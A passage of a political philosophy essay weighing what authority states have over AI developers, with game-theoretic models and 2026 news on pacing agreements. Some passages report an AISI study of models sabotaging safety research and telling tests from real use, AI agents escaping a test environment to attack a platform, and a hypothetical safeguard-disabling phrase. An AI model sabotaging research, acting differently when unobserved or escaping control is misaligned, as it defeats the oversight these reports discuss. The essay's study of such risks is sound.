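*Multiple Principles of Political Obligation* (Klosko 2004) extends the argument to goods that are not indispensable in themselves. Police and armies need roads, so people can owe a share of the cost of roads too. Klosko applies the same reasoning to scientific education and the industries on which defence depends. A minister could abuse this reasoning by linking almost any research to defence. Klosko accepts that nobody can say in the abstract which goods it covers. He also concedes that fairness alone does not justify making people pay for museums,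 operas or most help for the poor.

The levy provision is harder to justify as a fair distribution of burdens. Research on artificial viruses protects bakeries as much as AI developers, so if only developers pay, the bakeries are free riders. A special charge would be fair if developers gained more than others from the research. Developers could also be charged for the risks they create, but preventing harm already justifies that. Otherwise the money should come from general taxation.

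Fair play explains simply why a developer owes a contribution to one state and not another. In Klosko's examples, Anne owes a share of defence costs to the community that protects her, and Carl owes his share to the different country that protects him. AI complicates this. If Canadian research stops an epidemic, it also protects a laboratory in Seoul, which by Klosko's conditions might owe Canada something. Few people would accept a bill from every foreign government whose research had kept them safe. It seems more sensible for states to agree on their shares and collect the money at home.

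Simmons and others suspect that Klosko's theory doesn't actually depend on fairness. If what matters is how badly people need protection, the duty is to help provide it for everyone. Klosko replies with an example in which Anne lives inside the protected area and Ben lives outside it. If both refuse to pay, the people who do pay have a much stronger complaint against Anne. This is a good reason to think that receiving a benefit matters, though Ben may still owe something on other grounds.

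### The duty to support just institutions

Rawls later gave up fair play as a general basis for obedience, because he thought it bound only people who had voluntarily accepted benefits. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he relied instead on a natural duty, which people have regardless of what they have done or agreed to. They must support and comply with just institutions "that exist and apply to us", and help to create just institutions where none exist if they can do so without much burden to themselves. Under this duty, the translation company would have to comply with a just licensing agency, and a laboratory in a country with no AI law would have to give some help to people trying to write one.

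The obvious objection is that many countries have just institutions. In *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron supposes that New Zealand and France both do, and asks why a New Zealander has any special duty to New Zealand. Replying that French law doesn't apply to him isn't enough, because rebels can also announce laws that apply to everybody, and we would still need to explain why those laws have no authority.

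Waldron answers that a rule can be just even though it covers only some people. He gives the example of a father who divides a cake equally among his five children. A neighbour's child who watches over the fence and gets none has no complaint if his own parents have already given him cake. Similarly, New Zealand's laws settle the claims of people in New Zealand against one another. These insiders must accept the decisions of New Zealand's officials, while outsiders must only avoid undermining them.

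Outsiders can breach even this limited duty. In 1985, French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour and killed an activist. French officials then obstructed the investigation, which Waldron considers a further wrong even though they had never agreed to support New Zealand's courts and had probably never benefited from them. Similarly, a laboratory in Seoul doesn't need a Canadian permit to train a model at home, but it would act wrongly if it bribed a Canadian inspector.

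Waldron draws on Kant to explain why neighbours must submit to common laws and institutions. People who can't avoid living side by side will disagree about who owns what, and even well-meaning people will fight if each acts on their own opinion. Conflicts between neighbours need settling first because they are usually the most frequent and dangerous. This reasoning fits AI badly, because a model trained in Seoul can injure people in Toronto as easily as people next door. Waldron treats the boundaries of a shared legal system as provisional and expects the law to expand as people's dealings do. For AI, this argument supports international institutions better than it supports letting one state license everybody's models.

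*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* (2007) objects that Waldron conflates the duty of justice with the duty not to harm, and that he can't separate insiders from outsiders without relying on fairness. The objection about harm matters for an AI licence because the French officials interfered with a criminal investigation into a killing, which is very different from declining to pay for public research. Even if the officials did wrong, the translation company may owe the agency nothing more than not interfering with its inspectors and courts.

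### A private institute with the same aims

Simmons asks what would stop a private group from claiming this duty. He imagines a Montana-based Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which circulates papers, creates jobs and pays unemployment benefits. Even though the institute is scrupulously fair, Simmons thinks he would owe it nothing if it sent him a bill.

Waldron replies that an institution must do something that justice requires, as well as work fairly. Helping philosophers is nice, but justice doesn't require it. If the people in Montana instead set up an institute for the homeless, who were entitled to more help, and no other organisation was providing it effectively, Waldron thinks we might be bound to send the institute what it asked for. He admits that this conclusion is uncomfortable.

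In a country with no AI agency, a competent private safety institute might be able to claim developers' cooperation with its tests, but it would probably lose that claim once an effective public agency took over. Waldron says an institution must also be "legitimate", meaning there is a good reason to recognise it instead of its rivals. Its existing dominance is usually reason enough, since competing sets of rules would cause the conflicts that institutions are supposed to prevent.

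This makes the state's position depend on the job it does, and sometimes on little more than having been the first to do it. Simmons raises a related objection to Kantian theories. They seem to imply that if one liberal democracy conquered another and gave the inhabitants full citizenship, the inhabitants would immediately owe the conqueror obedience. A Kantian could answer that the conquest was unjust, but would then have to explain why the same charge doesn't apply to many existing states.

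Waldron's theory gives the levy provision little support, because most public research looks more like the philosophers' institute than the one for the homeless. It supports the testing provision much more strongly, because people at risk are entitled to protection. Even there, he mainly defends a duty to support institutions, and a further argument is needed to show that an institution may use force on people who don't support it.

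### Rescue at reasonable cost

In *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, the philosopher Christopher Wellman argues that states may use force because they provide vital benefits that nobody would have without them, and can do so without unreasonably burdening the people they coerce. In his view, life without a state would be dangerous even for decent people, because they would disagree about the rules and take revenge on the wrong person, or too much revenge on the right one. He does not think a state may coerce a person because it benefits that person, just as an investment company may not take control of your savings without permission, even if it would manage them well.

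His next chapter, *Doing One's Fair Share* (2005), gives an example in which Amy will die unless she gets to hospital, and only Cathy's car can get her there. Beth may take the car without Cathy's permission, and Cathy has a duty to lend it.

Cathy did nothing to endanger Amy, so Wellman's argument from rescue allows burdens on people who did not cause the danger. The harm principle allows such burdens only on its prevention reading, which sets no clear limit on them. Wellman allows them only when someone is in serious danger, there is no other way to help, and the burden is reasonable.

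Beth is a private person, so this kind of force passes the private-person test, as it does in Huemer's lifeboat example. A state has an advantage only where nobody else could carry out the rescue.

Rescue alone also can't explain why every developer has to obey. The state wouldn't collapse if the translation company ignored its permit, just as Amy doesn't need two cars. Wellman therefore adds fairness, arguing that rescue is a shared task and that each person must do a fair share of it. This argument works best where each refusal leaves more for others to do, as it did at the testing facility, and less well where it doesn't.

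### Sharing findings and funding defences

Suppose the translation company's engineers accidentally discover a phrase that switches off the safeguards in most large models. Criminals could use it to get help with making a poison. The company's own model is harmless, and an engineer would need two days to write a report. The company has not caused the danger, but the need to rescue others would justify making it tell the other developers. The agency should pay for the engineer's time, just as Beth should refill Cathy's tank. If the other developers need only the phrase, the agency should not also demand the company's training methods.

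A duty of rescue could also support a levy to fund defences. Suppose a $500 million programme to protect hospital computers would save 2,000 lives, at $250,000 per life. If 100 developers split the bill equally, each would pay $5 million, which the largest could easily afford but a start-up might not survive. If 200 million taxpayers split it, each would pay $2.50. A duty of rescue falls on anyone who can help with little sacrifice, so it gives no reason to charge only developers.

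One of Klosko's main objections to Wellman is that states demand heavier sacrifices than the duty to help others requires. Someone must ruin her shoes to save a man drowning in a swimming pool, but she doesn't have to enter a burning building that may collapse on her. States impose heavier burdens than ruined shoes, including military service. Wellman answers that we should subtract the state's benefits from these burdens. Klosko replies that this makes sense only if the benefit depends on the sacrifice, as it would if the drowning man paid for the shoes, whereas a country will defend a citizen whether or not she serves.

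Klosko is right about this. In an earlier reply, *Samaritanism and Political Obligation* (2003), he argued that the duty to rescue can't justify requirements to support the central functions of the state. The objection is weaker against many AI rules, because writing a report or giving up a few days of an engineer's time burdens a large developer very little. It is stronger when a long wait for a permit would bankrupt a harmless start-up.

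The duty to rescue gives almost no support to the rule that domestic users come first. Translating a foreign firm's manuals sooner puts nobody in danger. If early access to a model would protect patients, an agency that relied on this duty would have to give access first to the hospitals at greatest risk, whatever country they were in.

The duty to rescue doesn't justify the content provision either, because a chatbot's political slant doesn't put anyone in the kind of danger Amy faces. If a chatbot urges a mob to burn down a mosque, preventing harm is already a sufficient reason to stop it. Beth may not take Cathy's car to drag Amy to hospital if Amy understands the danger and refuses to go. The duty to rescue therefore justifies no more of the user-protection provision than Mill's example of the man on the unsafe bridge does.

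### Whether rescue needs an emergency

Unlike Beth, who takes the car once, an agency collects its levy every year. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* describes rescue as a duty of justice that arises from a direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim. On that account, the levy isn't a rescue. Klosko similarly thinks Wellman's duty is closer to charity, which deals with lasting problems and lets people choose whom to help. If so, a developer could refuse the levy and send the same amount to a malaria charity.

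The political theorist Laura Valentini takes a broader view of what states may enforce. She argues that within a political community, the state may enforce the duty to help the needy both by taking money and by requiring people to help in person. Many people think that after Hurricane Sandy devastated parts of the American East Coast in 2012, the state could take money for the victims but could not force anyone to go and help them. Valentini rejects this as a double standard. On her view, an agency dealing with an AI disaster could require a developer's engineers to help, as well as requiring the developer to contribute money.

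Meeting a child who needs rescue explains why a passer-by must help that child and not some other. But if children fell into the town pond every week, their need for help would be just as urgent, even though it was predictable. The town could hire a lifeguard and make everyone pay. It could also refuse to let people send their share to another cause, since the pond would be unguarded if enough of them did.

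Repetition does increase the burden of rescue. One ruined pair of shoes is a small loss compared with a life, but replacing a pair every day would take much of a person's salary. Likewise, an agency might reasonably borrow five security engineers from a careful laboratory for two days to help contain a dangerous model. If it did so every week, the laboratory would lose two-fifths of their working time. A law that relies on a duty to rescue should therefore limit each developer's total burden over a year, as well as the burden of each order.

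### Freedom under common rules

Followers of Kant think the harm principle starts from the wrong idea. Ripstein argues in *Beyond the Harm Principle* that the principle can't account for some familiar wrongs. If a stranger lets herself into your house while you are out, reads for an hour and leaves everything as she found it, you may be no worse off, but she has still wronged you by using your house without asking. An official who secretly copied the translation company's model, looked at it and deleted the copy would wrong the company in the same way.

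Ripstein would replace the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle" based on each person's independence from other people's choices. Kant thought force is justified when it prevents someone from hindering another person's freedom. On this view, everyone's freedom would be at the mercy of whoever was stronger if there were no law, so law doesn't simply trade freedom for safety.

This gives the state some powers that the harm principle does not clearly give it. The state may forbid intrusions that do no damage. It may also set limits that could reasonably have been different, such as how long a company may keep recordings of its users' voices. A Kantian could add that a dangerous training run wrongs people even if nobody dies, because it makes their lives depend on one company's decision.

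The same principle rules out other powers, because making people richer or better informed does not justify controlling what someone else does. The government-access provision mostly fails for this reason. So does the content provision, since a user who dislikes a chatbot's politics can still use another chatbot or none.

But independence is hard to measure. Nearly every successful product changes what other people can do, and a state could call almost any such change a loss of independence. Officials still need to estimate how many people a model might kill and how likely that is. *Sovereignty and Consent* argues that neither principle has priority and that they complement each other. That seems right for a permit. Officials can use the expected number of deaths to judge whether a training run is dangerous enough to delay, and the Kantian case for public officials explains why they should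 be the ones to set the threshold.

The translation company would then have a duty to respect a reasonable threshold even though its model is safe. It has a stronger case against complying if the agency has set the threshold ten times too low. Kant allowed subjects to complain about an unjust ruler but not to resist, though hardly any philosophers now forbid all resistance. A more moderate Kantian might tell the company to wait while it contests the threshold, if someone with the power to correct the mistake will listen.

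## Authority from better decisions and coordination

The agency may make better decisions than the translation company, which would give the company a simpler reason to wait for its permit than fairness or rescue does. Joseph Raz built his theory of authority on this idea. He argued that a body normally has authority over people if following its directives would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than using their own judgement would.

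### Raz's test

Directives must reflect reasons that people already have. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people already ought to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a tax law helps them do it efficiently. Similarly, developers already ought not to help anyone make nerve agents, and a testing rule can specify which precautions they should take. It is harder to find a reason developers already had to serve domestic hospitals before foreign ones.

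Raz thought that a directive should replace some of those reasons, because it already reflects them. The agency has presumably weighed the danger of large training runs against the cost of delay. A company that weighs them again and acts on its own answer gets no benefit from the agency's better judgement. Some philosophers object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz replied that people should watch for clear mistakes and otherwise follow the rule. A customer charged $4,000 for two coffees knows that the bill is wrong without adding up the prices. The translation company could likewise ignore a threshold that obviously had a decimal point in the wrong place, but not one that looks too low only after six months of calculations.

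The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought that anyone who obeys an order because it is an order neglects a duty to judge for themselves. Raz held that people can use their own judgement to decide whom to follow, and that they may act worse if they insist on working everything out alone.

Raz made an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves. A team of government psychologists might pick better friends for a man than he would, but it is still better for him to pick his own. This exception rules out much of the user-protection provision, because whether to fast is an adult's own decision. It also counts against the content provision, if companies and their users should decide for themselves which political views a chatbot expresses.

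The test applies separately to each person, body and question, so most states have authority under it over some people on some matters. Raz therefore doubted that any state has all the authority it claims.

### Where an agency knows better than a developer

A developer usually knows more than any official about how it trained its model and what went wrong. The agency may know more about which steps in making a nerve agent are hardest, because some of that information is classified, and it can compare incidents at several companies. The agency also makes no money from an early release. Raz listed ignorance, bias and weak resolve as reasons to doubt one's own judgement, and a developer whose investors are waiting for a product is prone to the last two.

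An agency can be a better judge than developers even if it makes more mistakes, because some mistakes do more harm than others. In a hypothetical case, developers plan 100 releases, ten of them dangerous. Their own reviews miss three dangerous models and stop no harmless ones, while the agency's test misses one dangerous model and wrongly stops 18 of the 90 harmless ones. The agency makes 19 mistakes to the developers' three. But if each missed model kills 1,000 people and each wrongly stopped one loses its developer a month's sales, developers still do better by following the agency, because its test saves 2,000 more lives. The same error rates would not give an agency this claim to authority if it screened for rude jokes, because catching two more models that tell them would not justify stopping 18 harmless ones.

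Raz's test also gives different results for different firms. A start-up with no chemists should probably defer to the agency about nerve agents, while a large laboratory with its own weapons experts may not need to. If the translation company can prove that its model contains no knowledge of chemistry, the agency has no authority over it about nerve agents under the test. The agency might still have authority over how the company protects its model from theft.

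### What government testers can assess

Government testers are fairly good at measuring what a model knows. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, which Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally scored about 50%, with the best reaching 67%. Even models that recognised a possible harmful use usually answered anyway. Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn the answers in training.

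It is much harder to find out how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The researchers could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's three models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. In another round of tests, two newer Anthropic models made no spontaneous attempt at sabotage. But AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so it couldn't rule out that they would behave differently outside a test. Apollo Research (2026), which also evaluates models, warns that models' awareness of being tested could undermine the assessments that the EU's AI Act requires.

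A test can show that a model is dangerous more convincingly than it can show that a model is safe. A model that correctly explains how to make a poison must have the knowledge, but one that fails to explain it may be withholding it. Under Raz's criterion for authority, developers should usually accept an agency's finding of danger, but they shouldn't stop looking for dangers just because a model passes.

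Testers also need access to models. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later in September 2026, the White House reportedly asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them.

The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Jake Taylor, who established the centre, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the capacity to check AI systems is not growing with their abilities, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. If he is right, an agency that judges better than developers do this year may not do so next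 year.

### When trust is enough

An agency that knows no more than developers do can still help them by coordinating their actions. Raz thought the ability to secure coordination was a major source of political authority, and perhaps the main one. Whether a directive can coordinate developers without the threat of a fine depends on what each would gain by ignoring it.

In this first game, two developers each choose between a fast release and a careful one with three months of extra tests. The table shows what one developer earns.

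| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Developer is fast | 3 | 2 |

Two careful developers do best because customers trust them both. A developer that rushes while its rival is careful wins some sales but damages that trust. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, the developer can expect to earn:

- by being careful: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
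- by being fast: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Care pays at least as well as speed if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3.

A developer that sees a 50% chance of the other being careful expects a payoff of 2 from care and 2.5 from speed, so it rushes, even though it would prefer that both were careful. Suppose an agency that both developers trust announces a common testing standard, and each comes to believe that the other is 80% likely to follow it. Care is then worth 3.2 and speed 2.8, so the agency has given each developer a reason to be careful without threatening anyone.

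In this situation a licence backed by fines would use more force than necessary, because a published standard would be enough if each developer could see that the others were following it. That becomes harder as the number of developers grows. If each of five rivals is independently 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all five are careful is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If a single fast rival is enough to spoil the result, 59% is too low, and each rival would have to be about 92% likely to be careful.

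### When a directive needs a fine

The second game has different payoffs, because a developer that rushes alone now gains more from the extra sales than it loses in trust.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Developer is fast | 4 | 1 |

A developer earns 1 more by rushing, whether its rival rushes (1 instead of 0) or not (4 instead of 3), so trust no longer helps. Both developers rush and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by not rushing.

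If every offender were fined 1.5, the payoffs for speed would fall to 2.5 and −0.5, below the 3 and 0 for care. Both developers would then be careful, and neither would pay. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect, but if inspectors catch only half the offenders, the fine has to be above 2. A permit could also work, because it lets the agency check a developer before the developer has gained anything by rushing.

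Raz's theory fits this game less well than the first. If the payoffs include all of a developer's reasons, obeying a directive with no fine means giving up 1 for nothing, so it would not help the developer act on its reasons. The directive can pass Raz's test only if the developer has reasons that the payoffs leave out, such as a duty not to endanger the public or to carry a fair share of a common burden. Adding a fine makes obedience prudent but doesn't give the agency authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a dictator's child whose orders people have reason to follow because his father's government will otherwise use violence. Few would say the child has authority over them.

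The payoffs also cover only the two developers. Two shops that want to keep prices high may be playing the same game, and fining whichever one cut its prices would make both richer at their customers' expense. An agency that fines developers for moving fast therefore has to show that speed is bad for the public as well as for the industry.

To find out which game the developers are playing, an official could ask whether a developer would still rush if it knew all its rivals would be careful.

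### The 2026 proposal to slow the frontier

Developers' own statements contain evidence of both games. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He worried that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hundreds of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Holland & Knight, *AI Pacing Agreements*). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not want to halt training.

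His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. This suggests the first game, in which companies are willing to be careful if they can trust each other. Evaluators could provide that trust. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that admitting them is a credible signal because it has a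 downside for the company. A company that planned to cheat would be unlikely to admit people with the right to publish bad news about it.

Other statements suggest the second game. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei as writing that regulation is the most effective way to slow down because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg have played down the danger. A company that sees little danger sees little benefit in everyone being careful, so a trusted directive will not change its behavior. The agency would have to persuade it that the danger is real, or fine it.

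Developers can't easily solve either game by contract. Holland & Knight warn that an American court could treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, and might refuse to consider the safety reasons for it. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making such an agreement, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Antitrust officials doubt that companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety, and the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that existing guidance on sharing cyberattack information may not settle whether companies can lawfully agree on the pace of development.

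This strengthens the case for the state as coordinator, because the state's own law discourages developers from coordinating with each other. The American government has so far declined that role. Trump promised on 29 September never to "stifle" AI's growth, and the accord he signed with developers that day requires audits but does not limit the pace of development.

Critics think the public is better off without such a limit. The American Conservative argues that the plan would create a cartel, since heavy rules would drive out newcomers that can't afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence, because a funder of METR, the group Amodei suggested, has family ties to Anthropic's leadership. These objections are serious for the second step, which would restrict competitors much as the fine on the cheaper shop would. They are weaker for the first step, which mostly burdens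 the company that takes it, but even there evaluators can create trust only if rivals believe them.

An American directive also gives little assurance about what Chinese laboratories will do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei does not want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones keep advancing. In the first game, a developer that expects its foreign rival to rush should rush too, even if it trusts its domestic rivals. Amodei would start with narrow international agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and leave a "speed limit" on self-improving AI for later. That order makes sense because neither side gives up much by accepting the ban.

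### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to having authority the "expert/boss fallacy". Stephen Darwall makes a similar objection to Raz with the example of a financial adviser. A client would make more money by following her adviser's instructions, but he has no standing to demand that she follow them or to hold her accountable if she doesn't. Raz could reply that the client is free not to pursue more money, so the adviser is only making recommendations. A developer with a dangerous model can't use this reasoning to treat instructions as recommendations, because nobody is free to ignore the risk of killing other people.

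A harder case for Raz involves George, who opposes the Nazis. They ask him to run a chemical weapons factory, and he accepts because he is so incompetent that he will produce fewer weapons than anyone else they could appoint. Following their orders is the best way for George to act on his own reasons, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Adams would add further conditions, including that an authority must be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility of directing others. An AI agency that met these conditions would publish and correct its errors. But a well-run private institute could meet them too, so they don't show why the state should be in charge. The state's advantage is in coordination, because if several institutes set different standards, developers would be unsure which ones their rivals were following.

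Raz's test also does little to show when force is justified. A father with a dangerous heart condition may have a duty to his children to follow his doctor's orders, but the doctor has no right to fine him for eating butter. So in the second game, where only a fine changes what developers do, the state needs a separate justification for collecting it. Preventing harm can justify the fine if rushed models endanger the public, but not if rushing only takes sales from a rival.

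### Whether government makes the danger worse

An agency with poor incentives fails Raz's test even if it employs brilliant people. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argued that government involvement would make AI more dangerous. He thinks companies take better account of the distant future than politicians do. A farmer about to retire doesn't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician about to leave office has no asset to sell whose price reflects the long-term effects of his decisions.

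The comparison works for damage that lowers the company's value. But a developer's share price reflects only the losses from a catastrophe that the company would have to pay for, and most of the losses would fall on other people. One reader also replied to Tabarrok that if politicians followed only self-interest, democracy would be pointless.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo worried that governments might be worse than companies at making AI do what people intend, or might use their control over it to become totalitarian. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, agreed that regulation often goes badly but compared it to surgery on a patient who would probably die without the operation. Ngo distrusted this kind of argument because people who wrongly believe disaster is near may cause one by taking desperate measures.

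Kokotajlo's minimal proposal avoids much of this disagreement. It would require developers to tell the public what their most capable internal systems can do. Officials need far less skill to enforce this rule than to decide which models are safe, and outsiders can check what developers report. A mediocre agency could therefore pass Raz's test for reporting rules even if it fails the test for permits.

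Critics are right to insist on judging the agency as it exists. According to the Associated Press, staff at the American testing centre now report informally to the White House. This worries people who think officials may tone down findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money. A developer deciding whether to trust the centre's findings would need to know which group is right.

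### Directives that nobody can read

People cannot follow a directive they don't know about. David Enoch, who has developed an account of how authorities give people reasons, holds that an authority must communicate its intention to the person it directs. The American framework for testing models before release remains unpublished, so a start-up that has never seen it can't follow it, even if its contents are wise.

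An agency can still keep its test questions secret if developers know which models the rules cover, which results would delay a release, and how long the delay would last.

Secrecy harms coordination even more. In the first game, a developer has to believe that its rival is at least two-thirds likely to be careful, so it needs to know what the agency told each of them. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part. A developer that submits its own model for 30 days of testing may therefore be unable to find out whether its rival did the same.

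## Authority from democratic lawmaking and its limits

An agency's good judgment can show developers what they ought to do, but it doesn't give the agency authority over them. A legislature may have authority without knowing more than anyone else, because the people bound by its laws had an equal say in choosing its members. Voters disagree about levies and chatbots' politics as much as they do about safety, so democratic authority could reach well beyond preventing harm.

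### Christiano's argument from public equality

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano bases the authority of democracy on the equal standing of citizens:

1. Everyone's interests matter equally, so a just society advances them equally.
2. Citizens disagree about what this requires. Each knows their own life best and tends, often without noticing, to favour arrangements that suit people like themselves.
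3. They share one set of laws. If one group imposes its view, everyone else has reason to think that their interests count for less.
4. People therefore need to be able to see that society treats them as equals, even when they think a law is mistaken.
5. Given the disagreement, only an equal say in making the laws can show them this.
6. Someone who breaks a democratic law because he disagrees with it puts his own judgement above everyone else's, which treats his fellow citizens as inferiors. He has a duty not to do that.

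Citizens owe this duty to one another, and it doesn't depend on the content of the law. Suppose a parliament sets the permit threshold after an open debate, and the translation company's directors supported the losing side. If they start training without a permit, they decide for themselves a question on which everybody had a say. Their fellow citizens could object to this even though the model is harmless.

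The argument explains well why a mistaken law can bind people who never agreed to it. It is less clear that people who disobey a law always treat others as inferiors. A driver who crosses an empty junction on a red light at 3 a.m. may think no less of anybody. The company's disobedience looks worse, because it trains while its rivals wait for their permits.

Christiano thinks a majority loses its authority when it denies public equality by taking away some citizens' votes or basic liberties. He thinks its authority is also weaker over a minority that loses on nearly every issue. AI developers are hardly such a minority, since their executives sign accords with presidents. But if a large laboratory's lobbyists wrote the threshold to burden smaller rivals, the translation company could fairly object that it never had an equal say.

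The argument from democratic lawmaking applies more directly to statutes than to agency decisions. If the legislature only told officials to "make AI safe", any threshold they set would reflect their own judgement, and people who ignored it would not clearly be putting themselves above their fellow citizens.

### Waldron's argument from disagreement

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron observes that people need a common course of action but disagree about which one to take, a condition he calls the circumstances of politics. He argues that majority voting respects both sides because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible without giving anyone's more. In a chamber of 100, a rule requiring 67 votes would let 34 members defeat 66, so each opponent would count for nearly twice as much as each supporter.

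People also disagree about rights, and Waldron thinks they should settle those disagreements the same way. He therefore opposes letting judges strike down laws, at least in societies with working legislatures and a general respect for rights. Judges disagree about rights too, and they settle their disagreements by majority vote, sometimes by five to four.

The permit threshold fits Waldron's two facts well, because developers need one number and disagree about what it should be. Fasting plans fit less well, because one adult can ask a chatbot for a plan and another can refuse to without their needing a common policy. Waldron could reply that people also disagree about whether fasting is a private matter, and that somebody has to settle that. This is true, but if it is enough to justify a vote, almost nothing lies outside the majority's authority.

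### Public reason

Other philosophers think an equal vote isn't enough, because the majority must also be able to justify its coercion to the people it coerces. This requirement is called public reason. In Rawls's version, political power is legitimate when officials use it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. "Reasonable" here means roughly willing to live with others on fair terms. Legitimacy in this sense requires less than justice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so institutions can be legitimate and still somewhat unjust.

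Rawls applied the requirement mainly to constitutional essentials and basic justice, and left most ordinary legislation to the vote. Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), was stricter. He thought a rule has authority over people only if each of them, reasoning from their own values, would have enough reason to prefer it to no rule on the subject.

By that standard, the translation company can't reject the permit provision merely because a better threshold exists. Its staff could die in an epidemic like anyone else, so even a badly set threshold may be better for them than no screening. They have a much easier case against the levy, since they could reasonably prefer no levy.

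Public reason faces its own difficulty because reasonable people disagree about it too. Some religious voters see no duty to leave their faith out of politics. A defender of public reason has to say either that these voters are unreasonable, which seems insulting, or that the duty need not be justified to them, which looks like an exception made for the defender's own view.

### How the theories divide over four provisions

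| Provision | Christiano | Waldron | Public reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-protection | Binding unless it overrides basic personal liberties | Binding after a fair vote | Depends on reasons the users themselves could accept |
| Levy | Binding | Binding | Binding for Rawls; doubtful for Gaus |
| Government-access | Binding on citizens | Binding on citizens | Security is a shared reason; favouring domestic firms is harder to justify |
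| Content | Probably not binding | Binding after a fair vote, even if unwise | Doubtful, because people disagree about what is neutral |

The levy is easier to justify by democratic lawmaking than by most other sources of authority. A duty of rescue gave no reason to charge only developers. Under a democratic theory, voters may decide who pays, provided they don't single out a group they despise.

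Whether these theories justify a rule that protects users depends on the rule's purpose. Many gamblers accept the reason for limiting features that keep them playing, as shown by those who ask casinos to turn them away. A ban on advice about religious fasting, passed because most voters find the practice foolish, would fail the public-reason test. Christiano would probably object to it too, because it treats believers' judgement about their own lives as less important than other people's.

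The content provision could damage the democratic procedure that gives it authority. Voters increasingly learn about candidates from chatbots. If officials decide which answers about an election are neutral, the current government can influence whether voters replace it. Christiano has a principled reason to deny that a majority may do this. Waldron has to rely on legislators to see the danger, so his theory is weakest on this provision.

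### Huemer's objection to majorities

Huemer imagines that you are in a bar with colleagues and students. Someone proposes that you pay for everyone's drinks. You refuse, but the others outvote you. Clearly they may not lock you up until you pay. Huemer concludes that a majority, however large, may not do to someone what its members may not do individually.

Christiano and Waldron defend voting as a fair way to settle questions that people have to settle together, not as a way to add up votes into a right that no voter had. The bar example involves no such question, because everyone can pay for their own drinks. Suppose instead that the ten of you break a table and owe the landlord $300. Some want to split the bill equally, while others want the heaviest drinkers to pay more. The group votes seven to three for $30 each. A man who sincerely thinks he owes $10 now seems bound to pay $30, although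 no one else in the group could have set his share alone.

So a majority can sometimes do what its members may not do individually. But this majority only made a vague debt definite. It could not have made the man pay the whole $300 or contribute to a new piano. Similarly, the example supports using a vote under the levy provision to set each developer's share of the cost of research that people already have a duty to fund, such as research on defences against epidemics. People seem to have no such duty to fund research on Roman pottery, just as the man had no duty to contribute to a piano.

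Many democrats want the state's authority to extend further than this, since legislatures fund museums as well as epidemic defences. Christiano's argument supports that wider authority because it doesn't require people to have an earlier debt, only to share a society and disagree about how to run it. Huemer can reply that a state that claims to command its subjects treats them as inferiors far more plainly than a lawbreaker does. This reply is strong against a dictator but weaker where the people giving the orders must also obey them and can lose office at the next election.

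### The demand for public approval of AGI

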